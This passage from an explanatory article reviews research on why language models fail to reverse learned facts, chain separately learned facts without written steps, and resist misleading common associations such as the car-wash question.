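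To test this, Wang and Sun first removed names and represented each person as a single symbol with its own list of numbers. The model trained on many pairs of facts in both directions, plus other facts in one direction only, and then had to supply the missing directions. Ordinary transformers did well, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98. This measure averages 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, so it equals 1 when that answer always comes first. These are the best scores at any point in training, so they slightly overstate how well the models did. When Wang and Sun gave each person a name made of two tokens, accuracy on reversed facts fell to 0.0%.

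One of the two reasons they offer is that the network can represent the same person inconsistently. It builds its representation of a person named in the question in the lower layers, and of a person it is about to name in the upper layers, and nothing forces the two to match. If they don't match, a fact attached to one is of no use to the other.

The second is entanglement, meaning that learning about one person disturbs what the network holds about another. Suppose a layer produces representations a and b of two people, using internal activations α and β. After one training step of size η on a penalty L, the representation of the first person changes by

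Δa = −η ‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η (αᵀβ) ∂L/∂b

The first term is the correction that a needed. The second is a share of the correction that b needed, and its size depends on αᵀβ, the overlap between the two sets of activations. The activations for people with similar names will tend to overlap more, so the model partly applies facts about one person to the other.

Wang and Sun found some support for both reasons by changing the network. They built a version that predicts the representation of the next concept instead of the tokens of its name, so that a person has the same representation in both roles. This version could reverse facts, but it got worse as they added layers or made more people share a first or last name. When 20 people shared each name, accuracy in the deeper versions fell close to zero. Accuracy improved a great deal when they added a memory layer that keeps names apart. The memory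 layer did not help ordinary transformers, which suggests that inconsistency is the first obstacle.

This looks compatible with the explanation from training order. Training never requires the network to produce the name, and the network has no shared representation through which the forward fact could help. But the experiments used artificial worlds with two-token names and one-to-one relations. The repaired design also works only if someone specifies where in the network the concepts are, and its memory layer is built on the assumption that every name belongs to a different concept, so it would handle synonyms poorly. Whether binding failures explain what happens in a large chatbot is an open question.

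### Two entries instead of one

A repaired model that can answer in both directions may have learned one fact that it can use in either direction, or two separate facts. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) investigated which of these happens in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*.

They compared two repairs. One was a model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. The other was a left-to-right model that first sees a copy of the fact with some words hidden and then writes it out in full. They taught both models most or many of the facts in both directions and tested reversal on facts taught in only one. They then repeated the training without ever hiding the source, the item that comes first in the training sentence and answers the reversed question.

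| Test facts | Fills in hidden words | Left-to-right, with a masked copy | Source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column shows that seeing the text on both sides doesn't help unless training at some point makes the model supply the source from the rest of the fact. The repairs work because they train the model to answer the reverse question, even if they don't appear to.

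Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' internal states when answering the forward and reverse questions about the same fact, and found them far apart. They also used a simple linear probe to try to recognise the step from a fact to its own reverse. In the left-to-right model, the probe could not distinguish this step from a step to an unrelated fact. In the other model, it mostly misclassified the step as one to another fact about the same source. This suggests that the models store the two directions as separate entries, although a linear probe would miss a more complicated connection between them.

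If that is right, better scores on reversal tests don't show that a model understands the fact as a person would. A developer who corrects a fact in one direction may also leave the old answer in place in the other.

### How far current models are affected

The best recent evidence comes from Calderon and colleagues, who tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, both since superseded. Direct questions asked for the item that came second in the Wikipedia passage, and reverse questions asked for the item that came first. Without a chain of thought, GPT-5 could answer direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had stored and reverse questions for 74%. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions.

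A nine-point gap is much smaller than the near-total failure in the laboratory, probably because facts on Wikipedia also appear in many other places, some of which state them in the opposite order. The facts about the invented celebrities appeared in only one order. Some reverse questions also needed an extra clue to make the answer unique, which may have made them easier. For example, "Which film premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival?" has many answers, so the question also had to name the director. The gap could be much wider for facts that appear only once or twice in the training text.

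Selecting only stored facts could also have distorted this comparison, because the test for storage required the same answer as the direct question and so might have favoured that direction. Calderon and colleagues repeated the analysis on all facts, stored or not, and reverse questions were still substantially harder. The pattern also held when they compared answers of the same type, such as people with people.

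Chain-of-thought reasoning cut the gap in GPT-5 from nine points to two. It narrowed the gap in nine of the 13 models, though not in the small open Gemma models.

The gap disappeared when the questions were multiple-choice. Reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models, and about as easy for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models hold the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. That conclusion seems premature, because a multiple-choice question includes the right name among the options. The model can start from each name and check whether it leads to the description, which requires only the forward fact. A chain of thought may help similarly, by letting the model write down candidates and test them. The result does show that the information is in the weights in some form, and that the hard part is getting from the description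 to the name.

### Do people have the same problem?

People also find some things harder to recall backwards. Most of us recite the alphabet more slowly from Z to A, and would have to think about which line of an anthem comes before another. But Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark as a score of zero.

People who learn simple pairs in one order seem to learn the reverse order too, without prompting. In *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference*, van Kerkoerle, Pape and colleagues (2025) presented 31 adults with pairs of pictures and speech sounds in a fixed order over three days, then scanned their brains while presenting some mismatched pairs. The adults' brains showed a surprise response to wrong pairs in both the learned order and the reverse. Two macaques in the same experiment showed this response only in the learned order. The paper also reviews earlier work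 in which baboons that had learned pairs to above 80% accuracy scored 54% when the order changed, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Critics have questioned the human evidence. A review of 37 studies found that nearly all either trained the reverse pairing by accident, used instructions that hinted at it, or showed both items at once. Navarro and Wasserman (2025), in *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training*, designed a task to avoid these problems. Participants learned which picture to choose after seeing another, and on some trials the reverse of a pair they had learned was the wrong answer. They made more mistakes on those trials, as expected if they reversed pairs spontaneously, even with a one-second gap between the pictures.

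Human memory may nevertheless store a pair as something like two entries. Kahana's *Associative symmetry and memory theory* describes two rival theories, in which a remembered pair is either a single whole or two separate one-way links. Most experiments with word pairs have found no difference between forward and backward recall, which seems to favour a single whole. But *The effect of semantic relatedness on associative asymmetry in memory* reports that, for words related in meaning, the forward and backward links can change independently. If people do store two links, they differ from language models mainly in forming both after meeting a pair in only one order.

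## How models chain facts they learned separately

A model that can recall two facts separately may still fail to combine them. For example, answering "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" takes two facts in sequence, that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. Researchers call this a two-hop question. Hay, who links the two facts but isn't named in the question, is the bridge entity.

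A model can combine facts by writing out a chain of thought ("Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing"), or it can combine them inside the network and write only the answer, "Showing". The second method is called latent reasoning. To test it, researchers tell the model to answer immediately, with no other text. Most of the known failures occur under that instruction. They probably matter in ordinary use too, because a chatbot that writes out its reasoning still has to combine some facts inside the network within each step.

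### Facts that a model can recall but not combine

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented Russ, Hay and the other characters in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* so that the answers could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. They made up 693 sets, each consisting of a person, a spouse and the spouse's birthplace, and fine-tuned four models on questions and answers about these characters, each in 30 wordings. For 450 of the sets, the training text also included the two-hop question, which asks where the person's spouse was born, answered both with and without written steps, to teach the models how to combine such facts. For the other 243, the training text included only the two separate facts, and the researchers tested the models on the two-hop questions about these sets.

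All four models, including GPT-4o, recalled the single facts reliably and did well on the two-hop questions when they wrote out the steps. When they answered without writing out the steps, they did no better than chance. The researchers could measure the probability of each answer in two of the models, and in those two, training had not even made the right city more probable than a city from another question.

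Llama 3 8B did better when both facts about a couple always appeared in the same training document, answering some two-hop questions correctly without writing out the steps. But it may not have combined the facts, because a document that mentions Russ and later Showing trains the model to go directly from "Russ" to "Showing". The model also had some success without fine-tuning when the prompt contained the two facts mixed in with facts about ten other couples.

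Models can fail to join facts even when the prompt contains all of them. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) gave models prompts that listed the birth years of three people, such as Ann, and said that each was born in the same year as someone else, such as Bob. The models then had to complete a sentence about Bob's birth year. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The best models, transformers with 8 billion parameters, scored about 50%, and they lost most of their advantage over guessing when the prompt also included 500 tokens of unrelated text. These models were only pretrained, on about a fifteenth as much text as Llama 3.1 8B.

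Balesni and colleagues got their most informative result by mixing invented and real facts. They taught Llama 3 8B that the favourite programming language of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, a fictional person, is Scala. The model had already learned facts about Scala in pretraining, such as that Martin Odersky created it. Across 17 such collections, the model recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions, such as who created Nadia's favourite language, without writing any steps. No existing text linked Nadia to Odersky, so a model that named him had almost certainly gone through Scala. Since the model recalled only about 65% of the real facts, 20% is close to a third of the best score it could have achieved.

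Balesni and colleagues could not explain why one fact from pretraining makes so much difference. Learning facts in pretraining is not enough by itself to let a model combine them. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models correctly answered up to 97% of questions about single facts, but only about 1% of two-hop questions such as "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?"

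Karmim and colleagues then added sentences that combined facts about some of the people to the pretraining text. The models then answered up to 76% of the two-hop questions about those people, but never more than 2% about people who appeared only in separate biographies. The researchers suspect that the models learned associations about particular people, not a general way of combining facts. If they are right, Scala may have worked because many web pages already discuss it alongside other things.

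The wording of the added sentences also mattered. Sentences that gave the friend's birthday without naming the friend raised the score to 54%, while those that spelled out the friend's name left it at 2% when used alone. Worked-out examples therefore didn't teach these models to combine facts without writing out the steps.

### Why the first lookup has to finish early

A network processes a question in one pass, from the bottom layer to the top. For the question about Russ, some layers have to identify Russ's spouse as Hay, and later layers have to link Hay to Showing. If Hay emerges only at layer 20 but the weights linking Hay to Showing are in layer 10, the network identifies Hay too late to use them.

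Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for this problem using questions about real people and things. One is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They copied the hidden state at "Imagine" from a given layer into a different prompt, one that makes a model describe whatever the state represents. If the model described John Lennon, it had already found the bridge by that layer.

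When Llama 2 13B answered correctly, the bridge first became readable at about layer 8 of 40, on average, and the answer at about layer 17. Across six models, the bridge was readable in 46–75% of the questions answered correctly and 41–78% of those answered wrongly, so many failures must happen after the network has found the bridge. Timing seems to play some part, since in four of the six models the bridge appeared later, on average, when the answer was wrong. The largest delay was in Llama 3 8B, from about layer 9 to layer 12.

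Biran and colleagues then took a hidden state from a later layer, put it back into an earlier layer at the same position, and let the run continue from there. For up to 66% of the questions the network had answered wrong, some choice of layers led to the right answer. This is an upper limit, because they counted a success if any pair of layers worked, and nobody could pick the right pair without knowing the answer. But unlike Ruscio and Thompson's edit, which directly raised the right token's score, this method adds no information about the answer, so the network already had what it needed for the questions it then got right.

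Layer order can't be the whole explanation. Balesni and colleagues point out that if facts were scattered at random through the layers, about half of all pairs would be in a usable order, so models would score around 50% rather than at chance. They also tried to force the right order by training the marriages into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the birthplaces into higher ones, but the model still scored near chance. Training the network to represent the spouse partway through didn't help either, because the training did not carry over to new couples.

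They suggest that the bridge may also be in the wrong form. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output, but when it learns where Hay was born, it starts from "Hay" as an input. A hidden state that is good for producing the name may be useless for looking up facts about the person. Wang and Sun explain the reversal curse in a very similar way. They too think that a network represents a person differently as an input than as an output.

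### Upper layers that only learn to output

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a more specific reason why the later layers fail. They trained an eight-layer model from scratch on 40,000 made-up facts about 2,000 entities. The training data also contained two-hop examples built from 95% of the facts, while the other 5% appeared only as single facts.

After long training, the model could combine facts in ways it had never seen, as long as the fact needed for the second step came from the set available for two-hop examples. If that fact came from the other 5%, the model failed no matter how long it trained, even though it could recall the fact on its own.

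When the model learns the single fact that Hay was born in Showing, the lower layers do the lookup. By about layer 5 the hidden state already represents Showing, so the upper layers only learn to turn it into an output. In the two-hop question, the lower layers find Russ's spouse, and the upper layers have to look up Hay's birthplace, which they did not learn to do in training.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by using a simple linear formula to predict the final hidden state from the one at layer 5. The prediction was almost perfect for single facts, as expected if the upper layers do little more than translate. It was clearly worse for two-hop questions, which suggests that those layers were doing more than translating. Scores on the failing questions also rose substantially after the researchers trained the upper layers to look up the remaining facts from hidden states.

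### Running the same layers twice

Their simpler remedy is a looped network, which runs its input through a set of layers, then runs the result through the same layers again. After the first pass identifies Hay, the second can use the weights that store his birthplace. Looping also makes the two forms of Hay more alike, because the same weights process both. The similarity between the bridge as an intermediate result and as an input rose from about 0 to 0.81, where 1 means that the two hidden states point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated.

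The table shows the looped networks' accuracy on the kinds of questions the ordinary network could not learn to answer. "Unpractised" means the fact never appeared in a two-hop training example.

| Training data | Network design | Second fact unpractised | Both facts unpractised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up symbols | GPT-style | 97% | 84% |
| Made-up symbols | Llama-style | 83% | 54% |
| Sentences based on Wikidata | GPT-style | 79% | 66% |
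| Sentences based on Wikidata | Llama-style | 74% | 62% |

These results depended on plentiful training data, with about seven two-hop examples for each fact. Zhang and Chen (2026) used only two to four in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*. Their plain looped model never answered more than 1.2% of the questions about entities that had not served as bridges in training.

They then built looped networks that convert the intermediate result back into the list of numbers that represents the word at the network's input. Two of the three versions answered almost every test question correctly, but only when training scored the final answer alone.

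Language models, however, train on every token. In "the mother of Ann's birthplace", the network has to work out who the mother is by the time it reaches "Ann's", but training pushes it to predict "birthplace" at that point. Under ordinary training, one of the two successful versions never learned to answer the test questions. The other reached 78% on average and then declined to 49%. At the end it could still recall the single facts and usually found the bridge, but it often failed to get from the bridge to the answer. Zhang and Chen don't know why. Looping therefore looks promising, but it doesn't reliably fix the problem even in a toy world with one type of sentence.

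### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Large models do sometimes combine facts internally. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the text "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They built a more readable copy of the network, in which many components, called features, correspond to something recognisable such as Texas, and mapped which features influenced which others. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour the output "Austin".

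The map was made from a copy of the model and might not be true of the original, so the researchers tested it by changing the features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that favour naming a capital, it gave words that were not capitals. Then they replaced the Texas features with California ones, taken from a question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is the best evidence for a real chain, because Dallas was still in the prompt and the answer changed with the intermediate step.

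The map also included a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" that skipped the intermediate step, "Texas". The two routes operated together, so a correct answer to a question like this may come partly from each.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose to publish cases where it worked. The Dallas case therefore shows that a model can chain facts this way, but not how often it does. *ADAG* (2026) notes that other researchers found very similar steps in Llama 3.1 8B, so the behavior isn't unique to Claude.

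### Tests that rule out shortcuts

Dallas and Austin appear together in many documents, so a model could learn to link them without using the fact that Dallas is in Texas. Scores on two-hop questions can therefore exaggerate how well models combine facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this by searching about 4.8 billion documents and keeping only questions whose starting name and answer never appeared in the same document.

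They also removed questions that a model might have answered correctly by guessing. Suppose a model correctly names the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. If it gives the same answer when "the person" replaces her name, it may just be naming a country that often hosts the Olympics. Of the remaining questions, they counted only those where the model could recall both single facts. Scores were about three times as high on a similar set of questions without these precautions.

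The results for 41 models depended heavily on the type of bridge, the intermediate answer that links two facts. Without writing out intermediate steps, GPT-4o correctly answered 84.5% of questions where the bridge was a country, such as those asking for the national anthem of the country where a university is located. It correctly answered 5.7% of those where the bridge was a year, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year someone was born. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the same gap.

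GPT-4o scored 7.6% overall, but this mostly reflects the choice of questions. Of the 7,232 questions, 6,975 had a year as the bridge between facts and only 166 had a country, so a single percentage can't describe how well a model chains facts. Yang and colleagues suggest that models do better with countries because pretraining text more often presents facts about countries together, which would fit Karmim and colleagues' results.

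OLMo 7B is a small model whose entire pretraining text can be checked in order. Of the questions it was unlikely to be guessing, it could recall both facts for 110 at some point in training, and it combined them correctly for 13. In 12 of those 13 cases, it learned the single facts before it began answering the two-hop question. So latent reasoning can emerge from ordinary pretraining even if the name and the answer never appear together in the text, but it was rare in this model.

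### Progress since GPT-4

Newer models are much better at chaining facts they learned separately. A set of questions from January 2026 combines real facts in unlikely ways, such as who won a Nobel Prize in the year you get by adding an element's atomic number to 1900. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. Without writing out their steps, GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. On three-hop questions, they scored 3.9% and 34%. Every model tested was at or near chance on four-hop questions.

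Gemini's scores are slightly uncertain because users cannot turn off its reasoning. The test counted an answer as wrong if the response included any reasoning, but some reasoning might have gone unreported.

Gemini also benefited from filler, the numbers from 1 to 300 written after the question. Without it, Gemini scored 46% on two-hop questions and 18% on three-hop questions. Filler also raised Claude Opus 4's two-hop score from 17% to 31%. The numbers contain no information about the answer and add no layers to the network, but they probably help by giving it more positions at which to attempt a lookup. If so, a shortage of layers was not the only thing limiting these models.

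By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could sometimes manage chains of four or five steps. One question from an informal test shows how its accuracy changed with length. The shortest version asks the model to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the element with that atomic number. Longer versions replace Belgrade with the national capital farthest down the Danube, then the Danube with the longest river through Ulm, and finally Ulm with Einstein's birthplace.

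| Starting point | Steps | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Astra clearly did better than Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, but the exact figures are less reliable than they seem because they come from repeated attempts at one question. The test had only 24 prompts, all written by one person. The difference between 70% and 62% could easily be chance. Some of the right answers could also be guesses. Most surnames have between four and nine letters, so a model that picked at random from the six corresponding elements would be right about 17% of the time. The 20% on the longest version is therefore weak evidence of a six-step chain.

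Still, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a larger set of tasks and also found that Astra does much better on those that need several steps in sequence, including multi-hop look-up.

Astra's improvement may be partly due to looping, which means running some of a model's layers more than once. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that Astra does this. OpenAI researchers objected that the coverage had caused undue alarm and said they had limited how much the model loops. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points out that a bigger model also does more computation before each word, so looping may not have caused the improvement.

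Longer chains quickly become harder to learn. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models on chains of two, three and four steps. The number of layers the models needed grew in proportion to the number of steps, and the amount of training data they needed grew exponentially. Presenting the examples in a planned order reduced the data requirement but did not remove it.

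Each network also has a limit on how many operations it can perform in sequence before it has to write something down. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define this limit as the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable intermediate step, and calculate upper bounds for Google's Gemma models. Looping raises the limit, but an ordinary transformer has to write out intermediate steps if the chain is long enough.

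### Hints scattered across documents

Models can also combine many hints from their training data, none of which gives the answer alone. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of the distances and directions from known cities to places with names such as "City 50337". All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the researchers added noise to the distances. City 50337 was Paris, but no training document included that fact. The model was trained on about 5,000 examples for each of five hidden cities.

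Afterwards, the model could often name the city, its country and the food people commonly ate there, without writing out intermediate steps. It did better than a baseline used to check whether it was just naming famous cities. In other experiments, models learned whether a coin was biased from the results of individual flips, and worked out a mathematical function from separate pairs of inputs and outputs.

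The network can combine five thousand noisy distances, yet it failed to combine the two plain facts in the Russ and Hay example, because the training tasks are very different. Training on two separate facts doesn't reward the network for linking Russ to Showing. Training on the distances does reward it for treating City 50337 as it treats Paris, since that improves its predictions, and each example pushes the weights in that direction. The question about food is then a two-hop question with one new fact and one from pretraining, the same combination that worked for Nadia and Scala.

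Models seem to combine the facts during training rather than when someone asks the question. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, and did not allow written reasoning, GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the cities. Fine-tuning was also unreliable. The models failed to learn some of the functions, and GPT-3.5 did worse than GPT-4 on the four tasks where the researchers compared them.

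### What writing out the steps can and cannot repair

Once a model has written "Russ is married to Hay", the word "Hay" is in the context. It enters the network at the first layer, in the same form as in the sentence from which the model learned where Hay was born, and every layer can be used to look up the birthplace. This avoids both the problem of layer order and the mismatch between Hay as an output and Hay as an input.

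In Yang and colleagues' test, a chain of thought raised GPT-4o's score from 7.6% to 92.8%, and almost no questions went from right to wrong. The type of bridge also mattered much less with a chain of thought. Years were so difficult in the latent version because the model, though it knew the facts, had to use a year it had not written down.

The 92.8% applies only to questions where the model could recall both facts separately, and a user can't tell which questions those are. If a model recalls each fact correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get two facts right 81% of the time and five facts right 59% of the time. When Balesni and colleagues trained facts into separate layers of Llama 3 8B, the model became worse at recalling single facts, and its accuracy with written steps fell as a result.

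An error in the first step also carries forward. Suppose a model is asked where Russ's spouse was born, and it wrongly writes that Russ is married to May, who was in fact born in Leeds. If every later step is correct, the model will answer "Leeds", and its working will look sound. The answer misjoins facts by giving May's real birthplace as that of Russ's spouse. The model could still correct the mistake, but having "May" in the context makes "Leeds" more probable. The written steps give a reader something to check, though they don't always match the computation that produced the answer.

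Writing out the steps also doesn't help if the model cannot recall one of the facts in the direction the question requires. GPT-4 in 2023 may well have been able to recall where Tom Cruise was born. But if it had been asked for the birthplace of Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, the reversal curse would have kept it from completing the first step, which is to identify Cruise as her son.

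## How common associations displace the right answer

When asked whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, most language models have answered "walk". The right answer is "drive", because the car has to be there. The question spread on social media in February 2026, after four chat assistants all recommended walking. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up test of 53 models, in which only five answered correctly across repeated trials.

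The question can be answered with a few well-known facts, but a shortcut association misleads the models. Such an association is a link that is frequent in the training text and suggests an answer the question rules out. People often write that a short distance is worth walking. They presumably have little reason to write that a car wash requires a car, since every reader knows it. *BrainBench* (2026), a collection of 100 brainteasers, offers the same explanation for its results. Models averaged 40% on its questions with an unstated physical requirement.

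### How strongly the distance pulls

Li and colleagues measured how strongly the distance affects the answers of seven open models. Their score is the log probability of "walk" minus the log probability of "drive", much like the selection margin with its sign reversed, so it is positive when the model gives "walk" the higher probability. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

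A model that fully accounted for needing the car would prefer driving to the car wash at every distance, and its score would hardly change with distance. None of the seven models did this. Their preference for walking to the car wash faded with distance much as their preference for walking to the coffee shop did, but it started lower. At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B scored 8.4 for the coffee shop and 4.9 for the car wash, and even the lower score makes "walk" about 134 times as probable as "drive". It switched to driving at 5 kilometres for the coffee shop and at 2 kilometres for the car wash.

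GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models that chose driving in the standard car-wash question. But it only slightly preferred walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away (a score of 0.9), so a modest reduction brought its car-wash score below zero, which means driving.

A correct answer can therefore be weak evidence that a model noticed the requirement. To check this in larger models, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of scenarios that differ by a word or two. One pair replaces a couch that is too heavy to carry with a lamp. Human raters chose the option that respects the requirement 96% of the time when it applied and 10% of the time when it did not. These results make the raters look more accurate than they were, because the same ratings were used to decide which pairs to keep. Claude Opus 4.6 chose that option every time the requirement applied, but also 18% of the time when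 it did not. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 92% and 31%. All ten models applied a requirement that wasn't there more often than they missed a real one.

When an object had to be at the destination, as in the car-wash question, the models missed the requirement 27% of the time on average, compared with 0–8% for other kinds of requirement. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the average model chose driving only 46% of the time.

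The original car-wash question is now too famous to be a good test. In Opper AI's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a poll of 35 models, 22 answered "walk" and 12 answered "drive". In another Opper AI poll, Grok 4.3 recommended walking, while Claude Fable 5 recommended driving and called the question "a fun little logic trap", so it may have recognised the puzzle.

### A ratio of frequencies

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, try to explain such errors mathematically. They treat an answer as the result of two hidden steps. The model first picks out a key, a cue in the prompt such as "50 metres" or "car wash". It then retrieves a task that goes with the key, such as choosing transport by distance or checking that the car will be there. Their main result compares the probability of the shortcut answer, y_s, with that of the right answer, y*, for a prompt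 z:

P(y_s | z) / P(y* | z) ≳ [π(k_s, t_s) / π(k*, t*)] × [P(y_s | z; k_s, t_s) / P(y* | z; k*, t*)]

Here k_s and t_s are the key and task of the shortcut, k* and t* are those of the right answer, and π is how often a key and task occur together in the pretraining text. The sign ≳ means "at least roughly". The last fraction compares how strongly each key and task pair leads to its own answer, and Hu and colleagues assume that it is at least 1. So the shortcut answer beats the right one by at least roughly as much as the shortcut outnumbers the right association in the training text.

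Suppose 900 training passages are about choosing between walking and driving based on distance, and 100 are about taking a vehicle somewhere to be worked on. If both kinds of passage support their answers equally strongly, the ratio of "walk" to "drive" is 900/100 = 9, so "walk" gets a probability of 90% and "drive" gets 10%.

The proof assumes that once both cues are present, nothing else in the prompt shifts the balance between them. This is a strong assumption, because the rest of the wording would normally count as evidence. If that wording were 20 times as likely in passages about taking a vehicle somewhere as in passages about distance, the ratio would fall from 9 to 9/20 = 0.45, and "drive" would become the more likely answer, with a probability of about 69%. Hu and colleagues expect their assumption to hold when the two cues have rarely appeared together in training. With many examples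 of both cues together, a model can learn which one matters.

They also give a weaker version, in which the prompt can raise or lower the weight of each route by up to a factor of B. The shortcut is then certain to win only if its advantage in frequency exceeds B². An advantage of 9 is enough if B is 2, since B² is 4, but it no longer guarantees a win if B is 3 or more.

Li and colleagues' measurements fit the weaker version better. On average, changing the trip from coffee to the car wash lowered a model's score by between 2.0 and 10.1, depending on the model, which multiplies the odds of driving by between 7 and 24,000. The change made the models more likely to choose driving, but in most of them not by enough to overcome the preference for walking. The theorem therefore describes one set of conditions under which a model will fail, and does not prove that models must fail whenever a misleading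 association is common. Hu and colleagues could not test the ratio directly because they had no access to the training text of the models they studied.

### Choosing between two scientists

The researchers could test whether models fail on questions even when the models have learned the deciding fact. Their main test, Scientist QA, has 2,925 questions. To build it, they collected profiles of 9,090 scientists, removed the names and used software to find the pairs with the most similar profiles. They then used Gemini to write a description that fitted both scientists in a pair and add one fact that ruled out one of them.

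In one question, the researchers described a theoretical physicist and mathematician who gave the Gibbs Lecture, became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, and never received the Nobel Prize in Physics, and gave Albert Einstein and Edward Witten as the options. Einstein won the prize, so the answer is Witten. In separate conversations, they asked as probe questions whether Einstein received the prize and whether Witten did. They also repeated the main question with both scientists' full profiles in the prompt. No model had web search.

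| Model | Thinking | Errors, names only | Errors when both probes were right | Errors, profiles supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | low | 23.90% | 18.99% | 0.17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 6.22% | 2.62% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | none | 37.23% | 34.46% | 3.38% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | yes | 10.56% | 6.04% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | low | 2.50% | 2.01% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | high | 3.15% | 2.59% | 0% |
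| GPT-5.2 | low | 11.76% | 7.91% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | high | 10.26% | 6.25% | 0% |

Guessing would give a 50% error rate, so DeepSeek V3.2 Chat did only moderately better than chance. Gemini's error rates may be low partly because it wrote the questions.

Between 36% and 80% of each model's errors came on questions where it had answered both probes correctly, so it apparently knew the deciding fact but did not use it. The errors almost disappeared when the profiles were in the prompt, which shows that the models have trouble recalling the right fact from their weights while choosing, rather than comparing two scientists.

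These shares are probably too high, because the probes are yes-or-no questions that a model can get right by luck. In the worst case, a model guessed one probe right on as many questions as it guessed one wrong. The questions it passed by luck could then account for all 66 of the errors that Claude made at high thinking after passing both probes, but only about 16 of Gemini's 57 such errors at low thinking.

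Another result supports the idea that answers compete. In all eight settings, when a model missed only one probe, it made more errors if the missed fact was the one that ruled out the wrong scientist than if it was the one about the right scientist. For GPT-5.2 at high thinking, the error rates were 46% and 32%.

The results contradict the idea that models simply choose the more famous name. Hu and colleagues scored fame by the length of a scientist's Wikipedia page, its views and its external links. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. At high thinking, GPT-5.2 got 8.2% of those questions wrong, compared with 13.5% of the others. Hu and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is a link between a person and a particular attribute, such as a university or an award. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because predicting which answer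 a model should favor requires counting those links in the training text.

The problem extends beyond scientists. In a similar test with 500 questions on each subject, GPT-5.2 got 7.2% wrong for athletes, 9.6% for musicians and 17.4% for buildings.

### Errands and receipts

Hu and colleagues' second test has 500 everyday questions like the car wash one. They started with a database of the first words people associate with other words, and used these associations to suggest tempting wrong answers. GPT wrote the scenarios and Claude checked them. In one scenario, the user is reporting a toll error. The payroll office scans receipts, but the toll agency wants the original receipt for a refund, so payroll should get a copy. One model chose to give payroll the original.

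Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 3.6% of these questions wrongly, GPT-5.2 8.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 16.2% and DeepSeek V3.2 Chat 36.4%. For 211 of the 500 questions, at least one of the four models gave a wrong answer. The prompts contain the information that decides the answer, so the errors are not failures to recall a fact about the world. Some of the scenarios are rather contrived, such as those about a trailer's breakaway switch and the key to a mower's fuel cap, so the error rates are weak evidence of how often the models err on ordinary requests for advice.

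### Conditions that have no effect

Other researchers had already described a similar failure under the name "knowledge overshadowing". *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) considers prompts with two conditions, A and B. Condition A overshadows B if adding B makes almost no difference to the answer y:

p(y | A, B) ≈ p(y | A)

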